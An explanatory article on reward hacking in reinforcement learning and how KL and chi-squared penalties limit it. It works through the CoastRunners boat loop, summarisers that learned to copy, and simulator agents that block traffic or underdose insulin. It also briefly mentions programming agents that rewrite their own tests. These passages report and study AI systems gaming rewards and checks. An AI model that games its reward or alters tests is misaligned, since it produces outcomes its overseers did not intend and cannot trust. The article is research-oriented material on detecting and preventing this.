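# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning agents and the KL penalty as a guard against it

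## How agents learn shortcuts, and what a KL penalty does

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent raises its measured reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the designer wanted. It occurs in video games, text summarisers, and programming agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. A common guard is the KL penalty, which penalises the agent for behaving differently from the policy it started from. Researchers have used proofs, small simulations and large language models to study whether this penalty prevents reward hacking, merely slows it, or changes its form.

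In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and ends up in a new situation. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training alternates between running the current policy and adjusting it so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In policy-gradient methods, the size of the adjustment depends on the action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than usual from that situation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the basic update as the average, over sampled actions, of the advantage times the gradient of the action's log-probability. This formula has no term for the task's purpose, so the designer's intent can influence the policy only through the reward.

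For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward often comes only at the end of the answer.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is what training measures, and the true reward is the outcome the designer cares about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between them the proxy gap. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually means better work. It becomes a less reliable sign of better work when optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent when the proxy was built.

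Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome must be. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines it relative to a reference distribution of behaviour. A looser definition also covers an agent whose true reward stays flat while its proxy reward rises, which makes it more useful for comparing experiments that measured different things.

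Some proxies are environment rewards, which come from the task itself. Examples are a game score and the output of a verifier, a program (such as a test suite) that accepts or rejects an answer. Other proxies are reward models, networks that learn to score answers from examples of human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a network to predict which one the labelers would pick, and used the network's output as the reward. A game score is exact, so if it contains a loophole, the agent is rewarded every time it uses it. A reward model is fitted to data, so its scores are reasonably accurate for answers similar to its training examples and unpredictable for others.

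### The boat race

The standard example of a shortcut comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it drove in circles there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

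The post describes only the finished behaviour, but the update rule makes it fairly clear how the boat probably learned it. An untrained policy steers more or less at random, so the boat sometimes enters the lagoon and hits a target. It scores points within moments, the steering that led to them gets a positive advantage, and the policy shifts slightly towards that steering. The boat then enters the lagoon more often, which produces more samples of driving there. In a few of these, it happens to swing round just as a target returns. Those samples score even higher, and the policy can shift towards that steering without the agent understanding that it has found a loophole.

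The agent meanwhile becomes less likely to race, although nobody penalises racing. Probabilities sum to one, so making the turn into the lagoon more likely makes carrying on down the course less likely. The agent also learns only from the situations it visits, and a boat that spends its episodes in the lagoon gets no practice on the later bends. Finally, advantage is measured relative to the agent's usual score. Once circling has raised that score, an ordinary lap that would have counted as a success early on is below average, and the update makes it less likely. Reward rises while this happens, so a designer who watched only the reward curve would think the run was going well.

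DeepMind (2020) analyses the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a bonus along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Such bonuses are safe if they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means the agent gains reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for leaving it, so a closed loop earns no net reward. The CoastRunners targets give reward again on every circuit. On this reading, the agent learned correctly, because circling was the optimal policy for its reward.

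Training runs are long enough that an agent can find even unlikely shortcuts by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained for two million episodes. A behaviour that starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability per episode would come up about two thousand times in such a run, even if the policy never changed.

Their summariser shows a similar progression. Reinforcement learning raised the share of summaries that began by copying the first three words of the source from 1.3 to 28.3 percent for Reddit posts and from 10.4 to 77.6 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the original model sometimes copied, that its copied summaries were accurate, and that the labelers, who were told to penalise inaccuracy but given no instructions about copying, reinforced the habit. It is arguable whether this is reward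 hacking. The copying model was accurate on 26 of the 30 Reddit posts that the researchers checked, compared with 6 of 30 for the original. But labelers, who could check for copying quickly, also preferred its output to the human-written summaries 96 percent of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign of a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labelers were judging.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

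The KL penalty leaves the flawed reward as it is and adds a cost for drift. The designer picks a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and measures how far the new policy has moved from it by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) ]

Here y is a complete answer, π(y) is its probability under the new policy, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and E_π is an average over answers that the new policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows how to estimate the quantity in a few lines of code that sample an answer from the new policy, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each policy, and subtract.

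The divergence is zero only when the policies are identical. It increases much less when the agent drops one of the reference policy's habits than when it takes up a behavior that the reference policy rarely shows. If the reference policy splits its answers evenly between two styles, giving one of them up produces a divergence of ln 2, about 0.7 nats. Switching entirely to something that the reference policy does once in a million times produces about 13.8 nats. If the reference policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

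Training with the penalty then maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the proxy reward. The coefficient β works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much reward a nat of drift must bring in to be worth having. What makes this objective unusually pleasant to study is that its exact optimum has a simple formula. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β·E_π[ ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

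The last two terms inside the brackets are the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), apart from the sign. That product is nearly a probability distribution, and dividing by its total, Z, turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it back gives

J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·ln Z

Z does not depend on π, so a policy does best when its divergence from π* is zero, which means it equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls this a "reward-tilted reference". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for an agent's whole trajectories as well as for single answers, so the formula also applies to an agent that takes fifty actions before anyone scores it.

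Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a sentence is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is exactly the distribution of sentences that the original model would write, conditional on their being inoffensive. Lowering β strengthens the update. At β = 0.1, the same evidence counts ten times, as if it came from ten independent sources. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty, where β is high, as modest.

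The Bayesian reading is attractive, but it also shows how reward hacking can persist under a KL penalty. A posterior is only as good as its evidence, and a proxy reward that overrates an answer acts as strong but false evidence for it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the target. Reward hacking is the first kind of failure, so better training brings the policy closer to a target, π*, that includes the exploit.

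### Two behaviours and a price

Suppose an agent can either do the task honestly or use an exploit, a behaviour that earns proxy reward without true reward. The reference policy uses the exploit with probability 0.001, and the exploit earns one more unit of proxy reward than honest work. By the formula, the optimal policy's odds of using the exploit rather than working honestly are the reference policy's odds times exp(1/β).

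| β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | Probability of the exploit at the optimum | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough to move the agent from using the exploit occasionally to using it almost all the time, with the halfway point at a β of about 0.145. This happens because fully adopting the exploit adds a fixed KL divergence of ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, however long the agent keeps using it. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.69 units of reward, which is less than the 1 unit the agent gains from the exploit.

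At β = 0.2, fully adopting the exploit would incur a penalty of 1.38, which is more than the reward it would gain, but the optimal policy still uses the exploit about 130 times as often as the reference policy did. Divergence rises from zero with a slope of zero, so the first small increase in exploitation always adds more reward than penalty. No finite β can therefore keep the exploit at its original rate of one in a thousand. The penalty protects honest behaviour only to the extent that the reference policy already favoured it. The formula for the optimal policy includes the reward and the reference probability but no measure of harm, and two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds the reference policy gave them.

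Real training runs may not reach this optimum. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each level of KL. Their policy was well below it after two million episodes, though more training closed most of the gap. A run can therefore look safe at a given β either because the penalty outweighs the extra reward from the exploit or because training stopped early.

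Published values of β are not directly comparable with those in the table or with one another. The formula depends on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs, so an advantage of 1 equals one standard deviation. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written summaries had an average reward of zero. That shift does not affect the optimum, and it left the scale in units of log-odds.

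The formula uses the KL divergence of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, but some training code averages it per token. A total of 6.9 nats averages 0.29 per token over a 24-token continuation. Over an agent's 10,000-token transcript, it averages 0.0007, which would be hard to notice on a chart. Code that averages needs a β multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer to keep the penalty equally strong.

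The KL that a run reaches is a better guide than β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could reach quite different KLs, so in some experiments they set a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text. In the two-behaviour example, 10 nats is enough for the policy to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 answers.

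### The case for staying close

The main argument for the penalty, which doesn't depend on this arithmetic, is that a proxy is more trustworthy near the reference policy. Designers build proxies with ordinary behaviour in mind. In CoastRunners, for example, points make sense as a measure for people who are racing. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model, at least initially, on human choices among texts written by the original language model, so the training data contained plenty of normal prose and very little else. Stiennon and colleagues noted the same limit in their reward model, which was trained on a small amount of data about a fairly narrow range of summaries. A proxy interpolates between cases that people have judged when the policy stays near the reference, but it has to extrapolate when the policy moves far away. An optimiser is very good at finding behaviour that the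 proxy scores too highly as a result.

A limit on divergence also works without a list of exploits, whereas tests and patches cover only the exploits somebody has already imagined. Suppose a reward model is badly wrong on an unknown set of answers that together have a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can produce answers from that set at most about 10 percent of the time, and a policy within 0.1 nats at most about 1 percent. This bound follows from the definition of KL alone and holds for every such set at once.

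The penalty also preserves variety in a model's answers, which even a perfect reward would not do. According to Korbak and colleagues, the optimal policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on a handful that tie. A model that always writes the same excellent sentence is useless, and improving the reward doesn't fix this, because the objective without the penalty gives no credit for variety. They cite such losses of fluency and diversity in translation, dialogue, story-writing and code generation. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a run without the penalty, in which the text degenerates into strings of repeated adverbs.

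How well the KL penalty works depends on the reference policy. For a boat that starts from random steering, staying close to that policy would preserve no useful behavior. A policy copied from human racers would be a better reference, since hardly any of them circle in a lagoon. OpenAI's post proposes learning from human demonstrations because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. A harder problem is that the penalty discourages any behavior that is rare under the reference policy, even if it is correct. An original and correct solution that the reference policy would find once in a million attempts receives the same 13.8-nat penalty as an equally rare exploit. The case for the penalty is therefore strongest when the reference policy is already competent and the designer wants modest improvement.

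### From melodies to summaries

Penalising divergence from a prior policy comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to generative models because they distrusted the reward. They wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and that data alone was not enough either. For their first task, generating melodies, they trained a small network to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. A frozen copy served as the reference policy, while a second copy trained on a reward for following textbook rules about staying in key, resolving leaps and not repeating a note too often. Excessively repeated notes fell from 63 percent to almost none. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until the original model assigned its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 available. The penalised versions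 stayed closer to the songs, and listeners rated them well above the original network.

The second task was to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters. The model learned to exploit the reward by writing the single letter N over and over, or a long run of carbon atoms, which has an unrealistically high value on one of the chemical measures in the reward. Jaques and colleagues patched the reward with deductions for very short strings and long carbon runs. Even with these deductions and the KL penalty, the model leaned towards simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its score on a measure of overall drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 while the other scores improved. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already highly likely under the original model, which matters because a KL penalty does little to discourage shortcuts made of common parts.

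Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model. The penalty kept the policy varied and kept its text within the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the specification, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to preserve coherence and relevance. For summarisation they used a β of 0.03 on Reddit posts and 0.1 on news. The summariser that learned to copy was trained with these penalties.

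A bug in the same project shows that the KL penalty, by keeping a model close to the reference policy, can keep its text fluent even when a faulty reward determines what the text is about. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model sought the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

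Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty in a form that many later projects copied. Their reference policy was a model already fine-tuned on human-written Reddit summaries, which made it more competent at the task than a raw language model, and they set β to 0.05. They wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from differing too much from those the reward model had seen in training. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. Yet the penalty was weak. If one summary scores one unit of reward higher than another, labelers should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing that summary rather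 than the other by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The penalty alone therefore cannot explain why their policies stayed well behaved.

### Trust regions limit the step, not the distance

Trust regions and KL penalties are easy to confuse because both use the KL divergence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) chooses each update to maximise an estimate of the reward while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a small limit. The limit is needed because the estimate is based on situations the old policy visited, which makes it unreliable for a policy that would visit different ones.

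Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in both OpenAI language-model projects, gets a similar effect with less computation. It takes the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, and clips the objective to remove the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) showed in *KLip-PPO* that this clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. In the PPO paper's example of a simulated hopping robot, the first update moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

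After each round, however, the updated policy becomes the new point of comparison, so nothing ties the policy to where training began. If the probability of the earlier exploit starts at 0.001 and each round lets it grow by a factor of 1.2, the exploit becomes nearly certain after about 38 rounds. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model went through almost 2,000 batches. A trust region can therefore slow an exploit, but unlike the KL penalty, it does not change the problem being solved, so training still moves toward the same policy. Jaques and colleagues made the same distinction when they described an earlier method, which used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, as solving the original reinforcement learning problem in cautious steps.

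*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* reports that PPO's limit on each step also makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly, provided the implementation is well tuned. Experiments that set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero still have this limit, so they don't show how a policy behaves when nothing restrains its distance from the initial policy.

Lambert reports that recent training recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty against a reference policy, and that developers now worry more about drift between the policy that generates the data and the policy in training. In one recipe he worked on, for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero. He justifies dropping the penalty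 by arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Wang and colleagues are less sure, because a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

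## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on plausible but slightly wrong rewards, using other researchers' simulators of road traffic, epidemics and diabetes. Each reward was an exact formula, like the CoastRunners score, so a badly fitted reward model could not explain the failures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same simulators in *Correlated Proxies* to compare the ordinary KL penalty with several alternatives. The simulators also compute the true reward, which the agents never see, so the researchers could measure how much of it each penalty preserved and how much it sacrificed.

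### Three tasks and their shortcuts

The traffic simulator models a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as possible and braking when the car in front gets too close. The agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars and sees only the positions and speeds of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. An agent can raise that average by keeping one of its cars stopped on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then never have to slow down to let anyone merge, but the people stuck behind the stopped car never complete their commutes.

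In the pandemic simulator, an infection spreads through a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a five-level scale. The true reward counts public health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues found that their larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness. The policy may well have been sound on public health grounds, and it counts as reward hacking only because the true reward includes the political cost that the proxy omits.

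The third simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the agent reads the past four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The two groups of researchers gave the agent opposite rewards. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment, which might matter more to a patient with little money, as the true reward. Their larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, even after subtracting $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues used health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized reducing the cost of insulin, so an agent can do well on the proxy by giving too little insulin. All the insulin results below use Laidlaw and colleagues' version.

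### More capable agents, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these simulators and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies included the right terms but weighted them wrongly. Others used a different measure, such as speed instead of commute time, or measured only part of the system, such as the speed of cars near the merge. They then trained networks on each proxy alone, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

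For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. With average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Past a certain size, the networks parked the car instead, which made the proxy reward jump and the true reward drop sharply. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions and warn that extrapolating a trend from smaller networks would miss them.

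Other changes in capability had smaller effects. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More testing in the pandemic simulator, which gives the agent a better view of the infection, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement raised the true reward at first and then reduced it.

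The other four proxies caused no such harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level. The networks were also tiny, with a single hidden layer of four units in the trusted policy for the average-speed task, so the sizes at which behaviour changed are only of historical interest. But the results still show that a flawed reward can look harmless until an agent is able to find the flaw, so a designer who tests a reward on a weak agent learns rather little about how a strong one will behave.

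Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by their distance from a trusted one, which is close to what a KL penalty penalizes. At regular intervals during a run, their detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities in the situation that the suspect policy had reached. One detector averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Given one bad policy and one acceptable one, it ranked the bad one as more distant 53 percent of the time for the average-speed proxy and 45 percent of the time for the pandemic proxy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector that used the range of distances within a run did better, at 71 and 88 percent. These figures are rough because they come from only 23 traffic policies and 13 pandemic policies, but they are an early sign that the average difference in actions can be a poor indicator of whether an agent is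 exploiting its reward.

### A definition based on a broken correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues first asked what makes a reward a reasonable proxy. An agent that maximises the opposite of the true reward will do terribly, but few people would call that reward hacking, because the reward never represented what the designer wanted. Earlier work by Skalse and colleagues used an extremely strict definition, under which a proxy is safe from hacking only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which hardly any real proxy does.

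Under the new definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw's reason for using the reference policy is that it represents the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

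The traffic case fits this definition well. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a sensible proxy. The definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in very rare situations, such as a driver stopping on a ramp for good, which humans almost never do. The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε.

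The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Pan and colleagues measured it over whole runs of agents they had trained and found a negative correlation for the speed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy using data from a policy that imitated human drivers. In most of the other cases that Pan and colleagues tested, the correlation was strongly positive and the agents still hacked the reward. A high correlation is reassuring only while the agent's behaviour resembles the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

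Under this definition, an agent that gives up a large possible improvement by optimizing the proxy is not hacking its reward, provided that it still matches the reference policy. Judging a penalty therefore requires measuring both whether the agent stays above the reference and how much of the available improvement it achieves.

### A lower bound on the true reward

The definition leads to a theorem about how much true reward a policy must gain. It uses the occupancy measure, written μ, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. It also uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between two occupancy measures. To compute it, take the ratio μ_π/μ_ref at each situation and action, average it over the new policy's own behaviour, and subtract one. Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* then states that

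[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref)) }

Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and J is the average reward per step that a policy earns, again with later steps counting for less. The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the rewards under the reference policy, which put everything on a common scale. The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, which is unobservable during training. The first term in the braces is the observable gain in proxy reward. The second term grows as the new policy's behaviour moves away from the reference, and shrinks to zero as the correlation r approaches 1.

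The proof standardises both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new occupancy measure can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The second term is therefore the most proxy reward that the policy could have gained spuriously. Any gain left after subtracting it must reflect an increase in true reward, and dividing by r converts that gain into units of true reward.

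Suppose r is 0.6 and a policy has raised its proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.21, the spurious part of that gain is at most 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations. If the policy moved further to get the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as one standard deviation.

Multiplying through by the constants gives a training objective of the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). A designer who trusts the proxy more can penalise drift less. The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does, since χ² would otherwise be infinite. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy beats the reference policy on both the true and proxy rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive.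 The bound is always zero for the reference policy, so maximising it in those environments prevents a loss of true reward but can leave the policy unchanged.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

The ordinary KL penalty measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's in each situation the agent reaches, but not whether the reference policy would ever have reached that situation. This is a serious gap in the insulin simulator, where Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that is only a little more likely than the reference to give slightly less insulin. The agent makes 288 such decisions a day, and each small shortfall leaves the glucose level a little higher for the next one. The two policies differ little at each decision, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure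 responds to those glucose levels directly, because the reference policy rarely produces them.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that other penalties on action probabilities have the same problem as KL. For any penalty from a broad family that includes KL and χ², and for any way of scaling it, they can build an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective while its true reward falls below the reference policy's. The environment has a good state that the agent can leave and a bad state that it can't. The proxy rates the bad state above the good one but agrees with the true reward elsewhere, so the two remain correlated.

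For example, suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 percent per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. This policy spends half its discounted time in the good state and half in the bad one. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 percent spends two thirds of its discounted time in the bad state. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is about 0.004 nats per step in the good state and zero in the bad one. The agent incurs the KL penalty only while it is choosing whether to leave, but it receives the bad state's proxy reward for the rest of the episode, so the change benefits it more when episodes are longer.

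When a language model writes a single answer, the KL divergence of the actions equals the KL divergence of the occupancy measures, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when developers train language-model agents over conversations with several turns or with tools. A user or a tool can respond in many ways, and an agent's small choices affect which responses it gets.

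### Rare behaviour under KL and χ²

The second proposed change is to replace KL with χ². Both divergences depend on the ratio of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the reference policy does. KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, while χ² uses the ratio itself. For an action that the new policy takes a thousand times more often than the reference policy, the KL term is 6.9 and the χ² term is about 1,000.

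Theorem 5.1 uses the square root of χ², which reduces the difference from KL but does not remove it. When an agent switches entirely to a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a thousand times, √χ² is about 32 and KL is 6.9. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, √χ² is about 1,000 and KL is 13.8. An exploit rare enough to be outside anyone's experience therefore receives only a moderate penalty under KL, but a prohibitive one under χ².

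The KL and √χ² penalties also differ for small changes. In the earlier two-behaviour example, no finite β could hold the exploit at its original rate of one in a thousand. A √χ² penalty can, because √χ² rises linearly from zero as the exploit becomes more common. If the exploit brings one extra unit of proxy reward, each increase in its use adds reward and penalty in fixed proportion, so any λ above about 0.032 leaves its rate unchanged, while below that value the agent adopts it completely. The same arithmetic applies to a rare behaviour that is excellent, so χ² worsens the penalty's bias against originality.

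In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues also propose χ² as a better-founded replacement for KL, in their case for language models that learn from human preferences. Their method is related to direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as primarily theoretical. The setting Laidlaw and colleagues study is broader, since the agent keeps acting in an environment and the reward may be any proxy correlated with the true reward. The two groups reached χ² from different starting points, which makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one proof.

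### What the penalties achieved

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in simulators of this size, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. A well-trained discriminator's output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The algorithm turns this output into a deduction from the reward at each step, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats. They call the algorithm occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO.

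Each reference policy was a network that imitated a competent controller. The traffic policy copied the standard formula for human driving, the pandemic policy copied a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used, and the insulin policy copied a conventional controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. Training started from these policies. For each kind of penalty, the researchers tried 7 to 14 coefficients with five random seeds each and reported the median true reward at the best coefficient. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

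| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL on actions (the ordinary penalty) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy reward, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
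| Proxy reward, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the agents ended up performing far worse than the policies they started from. The researchers tuned the training to cause this because they needed failures to prevent, so the figures don't measure how often reward hacking occurs in general. The runs do show that a trust region helps little. PPO's settings aimed to keep each update within 0.02 nats of the previous policy, but the agents still went from driving competently to permanently blocking a ramp.

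The ordinary KL penalty, at its best coefficient, prevented the collapse in all three simulators. In traffic, the agent still closed about 70 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the other two simulators, the penalty prevented the collapse by stopping the agent from learning much, and neither agent improved measurably. The pandemic agent gained 0.06, about the spread between seeds, and the insulin agent finished slightly below its starting point.

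Penalising occupancy instead brought the insulin agent about 86 percent of the way to the agent trained on the true reward. The table also separates the effects of the two proposed changes. Replacing KL with χ² while still penalising actions made no difference to the insulin result, but replacing actions with occupancy while keeping KL raised it by more than 24 thousand. Most of the benefit in that simulator therefore came from penalising occupancy, and χ² added a little more.

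The pandemic results are weaker for every method. The best, −10.24, came from a penalty on the KL divergence of situations, ignoring actions, and it covered only about a fifth of the distance to −2.65. A likely reason is that the best pandemic policy is quite unlike any strategy in the mixture that the reference policy copied, so any penalty strong enough to exclude the bad policies also excludes the best one.

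Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same comparison in a small gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes and can step into a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The reference policy earned a true reward of 5.86. Training with the ordinary penalty raised this to 6.33, and training with a χ² penalty on occupancy raised it to 9.17. They also trained a language model against a learned scorer.

### Choosing a coefficient without seeing the true reward

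Every penalised figure in the table comes from the coefficient that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward to choose the coefficient would train on that reward instead and need no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues list the results for every coefficient, which give a better idea of what a designer would get by guessing.

In the traffic simulator, the ordinary KL penalty gave a true reward of −1.33 thousand at its best coefficient, 0.00025. At the next value down, 0.0001, the true reward was −45.72 thousand, nearly as bad as with no penalty. The drop is as abrupt as in the two-behaviour example, probably for the same reason, and would not be visible in the proxy reward.

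The insulin agent's true reward fell more gradually as the coefficient shrank. With the ordinary penalty, it was −84.1 thousand at a coefficient of 0.015, −154.5 thousand at 0.006 and −459.9 thousand at 0.0015. None of the 14 coefficients produced a median above the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. Strictly applied, the researchers' definition counts all 14 settings as reward hacking, although at the better ones the shortfall was within the noise.

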